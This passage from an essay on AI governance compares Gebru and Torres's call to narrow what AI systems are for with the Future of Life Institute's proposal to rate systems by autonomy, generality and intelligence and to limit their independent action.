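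SAI would only partly satisfy the critics who want researchers to give up AGI. A program that had adapted to one job would have a defined scope, so testers could examine it as Gebru and Torres recommend. But if it kept adapting after the test, the result would soon be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) suggests a smaller change, reading the A in AGI as "autonomous". The institute treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and bases its proposed tiers of risk on how capable a system is in each. A developer could then build a broad and highly capable system but keep it from acting independently, whereas Gebru and Torres's proposal would require the developer to narrow what the system is for.
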